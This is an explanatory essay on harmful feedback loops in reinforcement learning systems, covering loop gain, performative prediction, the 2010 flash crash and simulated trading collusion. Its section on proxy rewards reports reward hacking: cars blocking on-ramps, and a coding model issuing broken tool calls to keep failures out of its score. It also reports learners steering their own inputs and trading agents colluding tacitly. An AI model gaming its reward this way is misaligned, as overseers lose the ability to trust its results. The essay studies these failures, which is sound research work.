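# Monitoring reinforcement learning systems in trading, networks and other sectors for harmful feedback loops

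## How a learning system can come to drive its own inputs

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and shifts towards the actions that earn more. In supervised learning, which is more common, a system learns from labelled examples to make predictions, and somebody else decides how to use them. Companies have used RL for jobs such as suggesting code to programmers and matching drivers with riders. In these jobs, the system's output changes the people or machines that supply its later input, which creates a feedback loop. Most feedback loops are harmless, and some systems, such as thermostats, are designed around one. A loop becomes a problem when it amplifies an unwanted effect before anybody notices.

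### Agent, environment, policy, reward

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a policy paper from the University of California, Berkeley, uses a hypothetical video app as an example. When a user opens the app, a video starts, and the user can watch to the end or swipe to the next. The agent is the software that chooses the next video. The environment is everything that responds to the choice, primarily the user but also the people who make videos. The agent has a record of what this user watched and skipped, and its policy is the rule that turns the record into a choice.

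A programmer could write that rule by hand, telling the app to show recent videos on whatever topic this user most often finishes. People would get bored, and the app would never find out what else they might have liked. With RL, the designers specify only a reward, such as total minutes watched, and an algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error. It sometimes picks videos whose effect on the reward is uncertain, and otherwise picks what has worked before.

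Q-learning, a simple RL algorithm, adjusts a table that holds an estimate of the long-run payoff for each action in each situation. The textbook chapter *Learning to Act*, from *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, describes the agent's experience as a sequence of steps, each consisting of a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. Each step corrects one entry in the table. Suppose a user has just finished two football videos, and the table's estimate for showing a cooking video next is 5 minutes of future viewing. The agent shows one. The user watches for 4 minutes and arrives in a new situation whose best entry is also 5. The algorithm discounts that 5 to 4.5 and adds the 4 minutes just watched, which gives a new estimate of 8.5. It then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one. If it moves a tenth of the way, the entry rises from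 5 to 5.35.

The 4.5 matters for feedback loops because an action earns credit for the situation it leads to as well as for its immediate reward. If cooking videos turn people into heavier users, the videos' value in the table includes that effect too. The calculation is the same whether the system has found out what a person likes or changed it.

### Live learning, retraining and frozen policies

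Textbook Q-learning updates after every step. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a conference paper, says that most deployed RL does not and argues that it should. Engineers usually train a policy in advance, keep its parameters fixed while it is in service, and train a replacement when performance drops. Live learning means updating the policy from its own deployment data while it is in service. The paper's examples are the ride-matching system that Lyft introduced in 2021 and Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool for which deploying a version, collecting data and producing the next version takes one and a half to two hours.

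Periodic retraining lies between the two. A company deploys a model, collects data on what users do with it, and trains and releases a successor hours or weeks later. Interconnects' *How all machine learning becomes reinforcement learning* (2021), a newsletter essay, argues that this amounts to a slow form of RL, even when the engineers think of each model as ordinary supervised learning. A long gap between versions does not weaken the effect, because it gives the current model more time to shape the next one's training data.

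The line between live learning and retraining is blurry. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor uses user reactions to produce a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours, which is live learning done in batches. Behdin and colleagues would distinguish the two by whether the system's own learning rule or a human-run pipeline triggers the update. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey, treats learning within a deployment, analysis between deployments and redeployment as parts of one cycle. For monitoring, how long each feedback loop takes probably matters more than whether it is called live learning or retraining.

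All three arrangements can be part of a feedback loop, including the frozen one. The app's hand-written rule never changes, but it picks videos based on the user's viewing history, which consists largely of videos the rule picked earlier. When the rule shows football, the history fills with football and the rule picks football again, so switching off learning does not break this loop.

One advantage of freezing the policy is that engineers can test it at length and then run exactly what they tested. Behdin and colleagues reply that conditions change anyway, partly in response to the policy, so the test results become outdated. That seems right, but it is a reason to keep measuring at least as much as a reason to keep learning.

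### Control, behavioural and exogenous feedback

Gilbert, Dean, Zick and Lambert, in the Berkeley paper, distinguish three kinds of feedback, all of which can be illustrated with a thermostat. In control feedback, a measurement leads to an action that changes the next measurement. The thermostat measures the temperature and switches on the furnace, which warms the room and changes the next reading. Its rule for switching on the furnace stays the same throughout.

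Behavioural feedback changes the rule a system uses to choose its actions. For example, a smart thermostat reviews past readings and adopts a more aggressive heating scheme for the winter. A companion paper, *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), extends the term to engineers loading new weights (the model's learned parameters) into a deployed system to suit it better to its surroundings. Periodic retraining therefore counts as behavioural feedback even when it is not called RL.

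Exogenous feedback passes through parts of the world that the designers left out of the specification. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) continues the example of the heated house: people change how they dress, other appliances draw more power, and eventually the temperature at the thermostat changes. The paper also describes a news recommender that optimises for clicks. Editors notice which headlines get exposure and write more clickbait, which changes a stock of articles that the designers had expected to stay fixed. The reward function has no term for such effects, and designers can hardly predict them. Statisticians would call the result distribution shift, meaning any change over time in the data a model meets. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues prefer the narrower term, exogenous feedback, because it identifies the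 deployed system as the cause.

A frozen policy, then, has control feedback and may have exogenous feedback. Live learning and retraining add the behavioural kind.

When several agents interact, each is part of the others' environment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a feedback loop as a cycle in which a system's output becomes part of its input, and notes that the cycle can dampen behaviour as well as amplify it. A loop can form between agents without a common design. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which one seller trims a price, a large population of consumer agents switches to that seller at once, the seller reacts to the rush, and the agents all respond together to that reaction. Speed makes this worse, and competition favours agents that act much faster than their overseers. The standard example in this literature is the 2010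 flash crash in US share prices.

### Loop gain

Whether a loop amplifies or dampens comes down, in the simplest model, to one number. Let x(t) be the size of a disturbance after t trips round the loop, for instance the amount of football in a user's feed above what that user would otherwise have watched. Let s be a steady push from outside, such as a tournament that adds a little football on every trip. Then

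x(t+1) = g·x(t) + s

where g is the loop gain, the factor by which one trip multiplies whatever disturbance is already there. If x settles, it settles where another trip changes nothing, so that x = g·x + s, which gives x = s/(1−g). At g = 0.5 the final disturbance is 2s. At g = 0.9 it is 10s. At g = 1.1 the formula no longer describes a resting place that the loop can reach, and x grows without limit. The table starts each loop from zero.

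| Gain g | After 3 trips | After 10 trips | After 50 trips | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75s | 2.00s | 2.00s | 2s |
| 0.9 | 2.71s | 6.51s | 9.95s | 10s |
| 1.1 | 3.31s | 15.9s | 1,164s | never |
| −0.5 | 0.75s | 0.67s | 0.67s | 0.67s |
| −1.1 | 1.11s | −0.76s | −55.4s | never |

When the gain g is negative, the loop overcorrects. For example, a navigation service reports that a side road is clear, so many drivers take it and jam it, and the next report sends them back. If g is between −1 and 0, the swings die away. If g is below −1, each swing is larger than the last.

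A gain between −1 and 1 guarantees that the disturbance settles, but at 0.9 it settles at ten times the original push, which may still be harmful. A runaway loop is also hard to identify early. In the table, the disturbance after three trips is 2.71s in the loop that will settle and 3.31s in the one that will run away, and ordinary noise in the data would hide the difference.

Gain also doesn't measure how long each trip around the loop takes. At g = 1.1, a one-off disturbance doubles in a little over seven trips. That is about a day and a half if a trip is a five-hour retraining cycle, about seven weeks if the company retrains weekly, and less than a tenth of a second if two trading programs respond to each other every ten milliseconds.

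When agents respond to one another in a chain, their gains multiply. If two shops price automatically, one at 5% below its rival and the other at 20% above, each full round multiplies the price by 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14, so prices climb 14% a round for as long as both programs run. When many agents respond to the same signal, their gains add instead. If each of 55 agents responds to a fall in price by selling enough to cause a further fall 2% as large, their combined gain is 1.1. A firm that tested only its own agent would measure a gain of 0.02 and find nothing wrong.

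In real loops, the gain usually changes with x, and growth reaches some limit. For example, a feed cannot be more than 100% football. The equation therefore best describes the early phase, when an alarm would be useful.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A system can enter a feedback loop just by publishing a prediction, even if it takes no actions in the RL sense. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative forecast of the economy would alter the economy it forecast. When a recommender predicts that a user will like a video and so displays it prominently, it makes the click more likely, which helps fulfil the prediction. A prediction can also make itself less accurate, as when a forecast of light traffic draws more drivers onto the road.

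The theory of performative prediction has a quantity similar to loop gain. Suppose a company keeps retraining a model on data that resulted from using the previous version. A 2020 theorem by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, as set out by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, shows that the process converges on a single stable model if εβ/γ is below 1. Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, β how strongly a change in the data alters the direction of training, and γ how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. This ratio is close to g but not equivalent, because it is a worst-case bound. A value above 1 removes the guarantee of convergence but does not prove that the process will run away. The theorem also requires a strongly convex loss (one with a single, well-defined bowl shape), which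 large neural networks do not have.

Convergence is also limited reassurance, because a stable model is the best one only for the data it has itself produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, and a different model, which would produce different data, might serve everyone better. They also point out that a deployed predictor can lower its error in two ways, by learning the population as it is or by steering the population towards something easier to predict.

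Whether a system learns to steer its own inputs can depend on seemingly harmless details of training. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a small prediction task in which a deliberately poor guess about one quantity made another quantity easier to predict on the next step. Predictors trained by ordinary gradient descent did not use this strategy. Learners often did use it when the researchers added an outer loop that ran several of them side by side and periodically replaced the weakest with copies of the strongest, even though the loss function was unchanged. The outer loop compared results over many steps, so it could select for effects that individual updates could not capture. In a simulated news recommender, the same outer loop made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

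As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners among copies of the environment so that none stayed to benefit from the changes it had made. This worked in the small tests but not well in the recommender. These are toy environments, and the researchers deliberately made drift possible in them. Still, a company does something uncomfortably similar by hand when it runs rival recommenders for a month and keeps whichever held its audience best.

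### Why a proxy reward can rise while the outcome falls

Minutes watched is a proxy reward. The app's owner presumably wants people to enjoy the app and keep it, but cannot measure that directly and so counts minutes instead. Thumbs-up ratings are another proxy, and they played a part in the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that a high proxy score usually goes with real quality early in training, but further optimisation then finds outputs that only look good. This is known more generally as Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

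Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) explain in *Correlated Proxies* why a proxy can stop tracking the true goal. Designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the true goal under some familiar pattern of behaviour, which Laidlaw and colleagues formalise as a base policy. Optimisation then pushes the system into situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches, where nobody has checked the correlation. They call this reward hacking when the optimised policy does worse on the true goal than the base policy.

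Their traffic simulation shows the mechanism most clearly. A few autonomous cars share a motorway and its on-ramps with simulated human drivers. The true goal is a short total commute and the proxy is average speed, and in ordinary driving the two improve together. The cars trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps. This raised the average because traffic on the motorway flowed freely, while the cars on the ramps stood still. On the true measure, where zero is perfect, the base policy scored −2,280 and the policy trained on the proxy scored −57,380, about 25 times worse. Human drivers rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely, so no amount of data on normal traffic would have exposed the flaw.

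A proxy can be worthless even when the true outcome does not fall. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that, over about 15,000 reward calculations in the training of a legal-reasoning model, the smoothed proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Anyone watching only the proxy would have thought the model was making excellent progress. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, this would count as hacking only if the true reward was below that of the starting policy.

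Both of those results come from training experiments, but the same thing happens in deployed systems. Cursor's engineers at first discarded training examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Jackson and colleagues report that the model learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept the failures out of its score. The engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

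### Four attribution questions

Four questions help establish what an incident involving an automated system is evidence of. Did the system use reinforcement learning? Was it still learning while in operation? Did anyone observe harm in the world, rather than in a simulation or forecast? Did anyone show that the feedback loop caused the harm?

The first two matter because many of the incidents blamed on learning systems involved fixed rules, and the literature on RL risk is imprecise about this distinction. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues call the 2010 crash a harbinger of what multi-agent RL could do, which leaves open whether the trading programs involved had learned anything. They also introduce a list of complaints against YouTube and Facebook by saying that the risks of RL "are not speculative", then add that these sites largely ran on static machine learning. They argue that a company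 that keeps retraining and redeploying models is carrying out a kind of "human-driven RL". That is a fair account of the loop but weak evidence about RL algorithms.

The right remedy also depends on the answers. The two shops with automatic pricing have a runaway loop but no learning, so suspending learning would not help, while a price ceiling would stop the loop. With live learning, an operator can restore last week's policy, but this won't undo any changes the newer policy has made to users' habits.

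The last question is the hardest to answer. Someone who watches more football after an app update may be responding to the update or to the start of the season. The simplest way to tell which is to compare users who got the update with a holdback group, whom the company deliberately keeps on the old policy. This comparison isn't possible if the company switches everyone over on the same day.

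## Flash crashes, and whether learning systems were involved

That comparison was impossible on 6 May 2010, because every trader was in the same US stock market. Share indices fell 5–6% within minutes that afternoon and recovered almost as fast. The main evidence on the cause is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), in which the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate US futures and shares, reconstruct the events from trading data and interviews. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post, reproduces the staffs' summary and New York Times coverage that adds some names.

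### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Investors were already nervous before the crash because of bad news about European government debt. The euro began to fall sharply at about 1 p.m. New York time, and by 2:30 the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. Standing offers to buy the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

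At 2:32 a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but officials identified it to the New York Times as Waddell & Reed. Barclays Capital supplied the algorithm, and Waddell & Reed set it to aim to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The whole order took about 20 minutes. When the company had earlier sold on this scale, using both manual trading and algorithms that took price and time into account, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

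For nine minutes the market largely absorbed the selling. The buyers included ordinary investors and high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very fast and rarely hold much for long. Arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock exchanges. The high-frequency firms together accumulated about 3,300 contracts, and their combined holdings do not normally exceed three or four thousand.

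In the four minutes from 2:41, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce that holding, while trading nearly 140,000 in all, and the E-mini fell about 3%. Then, in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, almost half of the total volume, but increased their holding by only about 200. They were passing the same contracts back and forth, which the staffs called a "hot-potato" effect. By then, standing offers to buy had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price had dropped another 1.7%.

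At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased somewhat, some buyers came back, and when trading resumed the price steadied and then rose. The sell program continued until about 2:51.

A second collapse, in individual shares, began as the futures were starting to recover. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had set their systems to pause after a large price move, and many of those systems paused at about the same time. Staff then had to work out whether the data were wrong, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Some firms came back with worse prices, and a significant number left the market. Sell orders kept arriving, including small investors' stop-loss orders, which trigger a sale when a price falls far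 enough and so form their own feedback loop. In some shares the only quotes left were placeholders that nobody had expected to trade on, so some sales went through at a penny a share and some purchases at $100,000.

By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal. The exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The harm was real but concentrated, as over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

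Pausing trading helped in the futures market because the exchange stopped everyone at once, including sellers. It hurt in the share market, where each firm paused only its own trading, so buyers left while sell orders remained.

### How trading volume can speed up a seller

The economist Pete Kyle describes the loop at the centre of the staffs' account in his slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*. The seller sold faster as volume rose, and hot-potato trading inflated the volume. The faster selling probably pushed the price down further for a while.

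A simplified version shows how sensitive such a loop is. Let V(t) be the number of contracts traded in minute t, and let B be the trading that would have taken place each minute without the seller. In the next minute the seller sells 0.09·V(t). Suppose traders resell each of those contracts k times before it reaches somebody who keeps it. Each contract then adds 1 + k trades to the volume, and

V(t+1) = 0.09(1+k)·V(t) + B

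This is the loop equation from the previous section with a gain of 0.09(1+k). The table starts from a volume of B.

| Resales per contract, k | Gain | Volume after 5 minutes | Volume after 10 minutes | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 1.10B | 1.10B | 1.10B |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.80B | 1.82B | 1.82B |
| 10 | 0.99 | 5.85B | 10.5B | 100B |
| 12 | 1.17 | 9.21B | 27.2B | never |

The seller follows the same rule in every row. Only the other traders' behavior changes, and the rule doesn't account for it. On a calm day, when a contract might be resold once or twice, the gain is below 0.3 and selling at 9% of volume is a sensible way to avoid disturbing the market. The gain passes 1 when k is slightly above 10. Going from 10 to 12 resales per contract raises it from 0.99 to 1.17.

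These values of k are invented, and the staffs' figures suggest that the real loop was weaker than the formula predicts. If 140,000 contracts were a third of the volume between 2:41 and the end of 2:44, the total was about 420,000, and the algorithm's 9% target was about 38,000. It sold only about 35,000 in the 13 minutes to 2:45. So it was selling below its target when the loop should have been strongest, partly, no doubt, because it used the previous minute's volume while volume was rising. A seller with only 75,000 contracts also could not follow the bottom row of the table for long. The equation does not include price. The loop explains why the seller sped up, but the price fell as far as it did because so few buyers were left.

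The rule's flaw resembles the proxy failures in the previous section, although the algorithm was not learning. It used trading volume as a sign of how much selling the market could absorb. That usually works, since busy markets tend to have plenty of buyers. On 6 May, however, volume was high even though the market could absorb little selling. One lesson the staffs drew was that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price) in volatile periods.

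### The dispute over the cause

The exchange and the fund company both rejected the idea that one order had caused the crash. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, said that the order's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. Waddell & Reed, the fund company, said in a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* that the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily.

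The comparison with the day's volume is a weak defence because it spreads 20 minutes of selling over a whole day and includes the hot-potato trades in the total. Net positions are more informative. Between 2:32 and 2:45, among investors trading to change their holdings rather than to pass contracts along, sellers sold over 80,000 contracts net and buyers bought about 50,000. The program's 35,000 contracts were less than half of that selling, which supports Waddell & Reed's case, but they exceeded the gap of 30,000 between sellers and buyers, which supports the regulators' case.

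A big seller alone does not easily explain what happened after the low. By 2:45 the program had sold 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. It sold the other 40,000 in about the next six minutes, at more than twice the earlier pace, and the price rose. The order could push the market down only while buyers were missing, and many of them had left before it started. The staffs concluded, fairly cautiously, that a large automated order "can trigger" extreme moves when markets are already under stress. Kyle argues that high-frequency traders' holdings were too small either to have caused the crash or to have prevented it. The traders cushioned the fall at first by buying, then made it worse by selling.

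In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, the CFTC accused a new suspect, the British futures trader Navinder Singh Sarao, of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them so that other traders see supply or demand that isn't there. According to the CFTC's *Release Number 7156-15*, Sarao's program ran continuously for more than two hours just before the crash, with nearly $200 million of sell orders putting downward pressure on the E-mini price. Hedgeweek, citing a later court order, reports that the program modified its orders more than 81,000 times that day, that only 81 contracts' worth traded, and that the orders made up 20–29% of the sell side of the order book, the exchange's list of unfilled orders.

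Sarao's program cancelled those fake orders at 2:40, a minute before the steep fall began, so they could have affected the fall only through what they had already done, such as scaring off buyers. The CFTC's *Release Number 7486-16*, from November 2016, says only that Sarao contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, which contributed to a sudden loss of liquidity, which in turn contributed to the crash "in conjunction with other market events". The CFTC's expert, Terrence Hendershott of Berkeley, mainly supported the first step, that Sarao contributed to the imbalance. His declaration, quoted in FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*, says that the program added to conditions "that the regulators say led to" the loss of liquidity, so he relied on the regulators, who had hired him, for the second step.

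FindKnowDo's commentary separates whether Sarao broke the law from whether the trades mattered to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, which answers only the first question. When a judge sentenced Sarao to a year of home detention in January 2020, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) still said only that the bogus trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

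The CFTC had the evidence against Sarao all along. James Moser, the agency's acting chief economist in 2010, told Treasury & Risk for *Trading abuses go unpunished* (2015) that investigators had the exchange's entire order book at the time but did not think to look for spoofing.

None of the competing explanations involves a system that learned. The sell program followed a fixed rule with a number that a person had typed in, and Sarao's program placed and moved orders according to a set scheme. Nobody has published the high-frequency firms' code, so some of it may have contained a learned component, but a rule such as "sell when the holding gets too large" is enough to explain their part. On the attribution questions, the sell program neither used RL nor learned live, the harm was real, and the case for the loop as a cause is good but incomplete, since thin buying and perhaps Sarao also contributed.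 The crash is therefore evidence about fast programs reacting to one another, not about learning, although Gilbert and colleagues called it a harbinger of multi-agent RL.

### The crashes of 2022 and 2025

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but made an input error that created one worth $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to an execution algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the day, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The main Swedish share index briefly fell by about 8%. In 2024 two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined the firm a total of about £62 million for failings in its systems and controls.

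The case for blaming a learning system is even weaker here than for the 2010 crash. The algorithm followed its instructions, which were wrong. A very large sell order arriving in quiet markets (it was a public holiday in Britain) would push prices down by itself, so a feedback loop isn't needed to explain the fall, although other traders' reactions may well have deepened it.

The crypto crash of 10 October 2025 did involve a very clear feedback loop. It began after President Trump threatened a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Many crypto traders hold positions with borrowed money, and exchanges automatically close a position when the trader's collateral no longer covers the possible loss. Closing it means selling into a falling market, which lowers the price and pushes the next trader below the limit. Exchanges closed about $19 billion of positions within a day, according to the data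 firm CoinGlass. The loop's gain is the value of new forced sales that each dollar of forced sales triggers, and it depends on how much traders have borrowed and how many buyers there are. Exchanges trigger these sales at a published threshold, so the loop does not require RL. It is unknown whether any of the traders caught up in it were using RL.

In a smaller episode in April 2025, a false post on X from an account with about 1,100 followers claimed that Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500 swung from 4.7% down to 3.4% up, and it fell back when the White House denied the rumour. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), by the Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, attributes the swing to a feedback loop among trading models that had taken in the post. That may be right, but the AFM identifies no model or firm, and human traders who believed the post would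 also have bought.

### How much reinforcement learning is in live trading

RL could be in use in the markets without having caused any of these crashes. The most direct evidence on its use comes from an earlier AFM investigation. In 2022 the regulator surveyed and interviewed a sample of the high-frequency firms it supervises. The AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, published in 2023, reports that several firms used machine learning on a large scale and that the AFM encountered no RL. The firms used supervised learning to predict a price a moment ahead, mainly from the state of the order book. The trading algorithm used the prediction as one of its inputs and had only a limited set of actions. Some firms said they might apply RL in the near future.

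The AFM adds that its sample does not represent high-frequency trading in general and that the findings could soon be out of date. More importantly for the present question, the investigation covered algorithms that decide what to trade but not execution algorithms, which carry out a decision made elsewhere, usually by splitting a large order into small ones. The program that sold 75,000 E-minis in 2010 and the one that received Citigroup's mistaken order were both execution algorithms.

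Execution is also where banks have been most open about using RL. JPMorgan's LOXM, which became public in 2017, and Royal Bank of Canada's Aiden, launched in 2020, both use it to execute orders. RL suits this task because each order is a trial, and the bank knows within minutes or hours what price it got. The public descriptions of these systems are promotional, though, and a phrase like "learns from past trades" could describe either a policy that updates while it trades or one that engineers retrain every few months.

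By 2026 the AFM's language had changed. *AI in Capital Markets* says that market makers and trading firms use "self-learning models" to forecast prices and order flow, and its annex defines such a model as one that keeps refining itself by taking actions and learning from feedback. Taken literally, that definition describes RL with live learning, and it would mean that firms' practice had changed completely since 2022. However, the AFM does not say how many firms have such a system or name any of them, and its earlier study found firms using supervised learning to forecast prices. Most likely, "self-learning" has become a loose term for any model that a firm updates often. The same document says that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not widespread.

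The strongest statement in the other direction comes from four economists in a European Central Bank research bulletin. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) describes RL systems as "commonly used in algorithmic trading" but gives no source. The remark introduces a simulation of investors who learn by Q-learning, and nothing in the simulation depends on how common such systems are. The article also reports that algorithmic trading based on machine learning accounts for 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets, citing *Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Foucault and colleagues, 2025). Machine learning is a much wider category than RL and would include the supervised price prediction that the AFM found, so this figure doesn't measure the use of RL.

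Itay Goldstein, a finance professor at the Wharton School who also simulates learning traders, is franker about the gap in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*. He writes that there are no available data on which market players rely on which algorithms, and gives this as a reason for using simulations. He refers to the "likely deployment" of RL in financial markets in the paper's conclusion, so he probably doesn't regard deployment as an established fact. Given his field, he is more likely than most to know of evidence if it existed.

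Central bankers have mostly talked about the future too. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in a May 2024 speech that deep trading algorithms could learn behaviour that "actively amplifies shocks", as reported in Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk at that point from the use of AI in markets, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In November 2026 he warned that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026), *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Four days after that article appeared, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr listed market manipulation by self-learning algorithms among the possible risks of AI, according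 to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. None of these warnings is evidence that a firm is running such a system.

In *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech from the same Bank, Sarah Breeden said that trading firms, for now, mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, and that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026). Given how far AI agents have come in a year, the possibility of rapid change deserves as much attention as current use. However, her remark is about agents that chain actions together, which are not the same as RL traders. An agent built on a language model may owe some of its skill to RL on programming or mathematics problems without ever having received a reward for a trade. If a bank let such an agent trade, RL would have been involved, but in a way that has little to do with the feedback loops at issue here, unless the bank also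 trained the agent on its trading results.

Supervised price prediction was common among the firms the AFM examined, and at least two banks have used RL for order execution. Nobody outside the firms can say what share of trading RL handles or how much of it learns live, and there is no official finding that RL caused any of the crashes described here. The claim that RL is "commonly used" in trading could be correct, since firms would keep a profitable method quiet, but no public evidence establishes it.

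A closer study of the next crash might not show whether a learning system was involved. An order book lists prices, sizes and times, and a sell order from a trained policy looks the same as one from a fixed rule. The CFTC's staff had every E-mini order from 6 May 2010 and still missed a trader whose method left a pattern in the data. Investigators would need the firm's records of how it built a program and when the program last changed to find out whether the program had learned its behaviour and whether it was still learning that day.

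## Simulated markets of learning traders: collusion, manipulation and runs

A simulated market avoids that problem. The researcher knows which traders are learning, can read what they have learned, and can remove one link of a feedback loop to see whether the harm stops. The drawback is that no real money is gained or lost. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, report that learning speculators can keep their profits above the competitive level without communicating. In their follow-up study, speculators that could plan ahead inflated prices at the expense of trend-followers. In *Ex Machina*, the working paper behind the European Central Bank bulletin mentioned earlier, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues report that learning investors withdraw their money from a healthy fund.

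### The Q-learning formula

All three experiments use versions of Q-learning. Let Q(s, x) be the table's entry for action x in situation s. After the agent takes that action, receives a reward π and arrives in situation s′, the entry becomes:

new Q(s, x) = (1 − α)·Q(s, x) + α·[π + ρ·max Q(s′, x′)]

The maximum is the best entry in the new situation, and ρ discounts it. The learning rate, α, is the weight on the newest experience. The earlier video-app example used α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9. Dou and colleagues call α the "forgetting rate" because a higher value also makes old experience fade faster.

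The exploration rate, ε, is the probability that the agent picks an action at random instead of the one with the highest entry. Designers usually start it high and let it decline towards zero. In the collusion experiment α is 0.01, and ε takes about 14 million trading periods to halve.

An entry changes only when the agent takes that action in that situation. If bad luck pushes an entry too low, the agent stops choosing the action, and only a random pick can correct the mistake. The agent soon corrects an entry that good luck has pushed too high, because it keeps choosing that action.

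### Two speculators who learn to hold back

In the collusion experiment, each period brings a new asset, such as an option about to expire, whose true value becomes public at the end of the period. Two speculators, both Q-learners, know that value in advance. A noise trader buys or sells at random. A group of investors ignores the news, buying when the price is below the asset's usual value and selling when it is above. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the speculators' and the noise trader's orders, but not who sent what. Each speculator chooses among 15 order sizes based on the last price, the last true value and the current true value, so its Q-table has 46,500 entries.

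The two benchmarks are competition, in which each speculator places its most profitable order given the other's order, and a cartel, in which the two trade as a single trader would. In an example that follows the paper's formulas, an asset that usually trades at $100 is really worth $103, and every 1,000 shares the speculators buy raise the price by $1.

| | Shares each buys | Price | Profit for each |
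|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 1,000 | $102.00 | $1,000 |
| Cartel | 750 | $101.50 | $1,125 |
| One breaks ranks | 1,125 and 750 | $101.88 | $1,266 and $844 |

The cartel earns more because smaller orders leave the price further below the true value. But it is unstable, since either speculator could make a one-time extra profit of $141 by buying more.

Dou and colleagues ran the market 1,000 times for each setting, and each run continued until neither speculator's strategy had changed for a million periods. With little noise trading, the speculators' profit ended up about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. That was about 10% more than they would have made by competing, while even a perfect cartel of two makes only 12.5% more. Nearly all of the speculators' profit came from the investors who ignored the news, and the market maker broke even.

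### Punishment when prices are clear

To find out what was holding the orders down, the researchers waited until learning had settled and then added an unexpected order to the noise trader's. The speculators did not react to an added order of 0.25% of a speculator's usual size, but they did react to orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%. In each of those three cases, both speculators traded aggressively in the next period, by about the same amount, then less aggressively in the period after that, and then returned to normal. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, in which a price beyond some limit suggests that somebody has traded too much and everybody then competes for a while. The speculators reacted this way even though neither had traded too much, because they cannot tell a rival's order from a random one.

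The most convincing test removed the last price from what the speculators could observe. Without it, they never learned the pattern, and the extra profit fell to zero.

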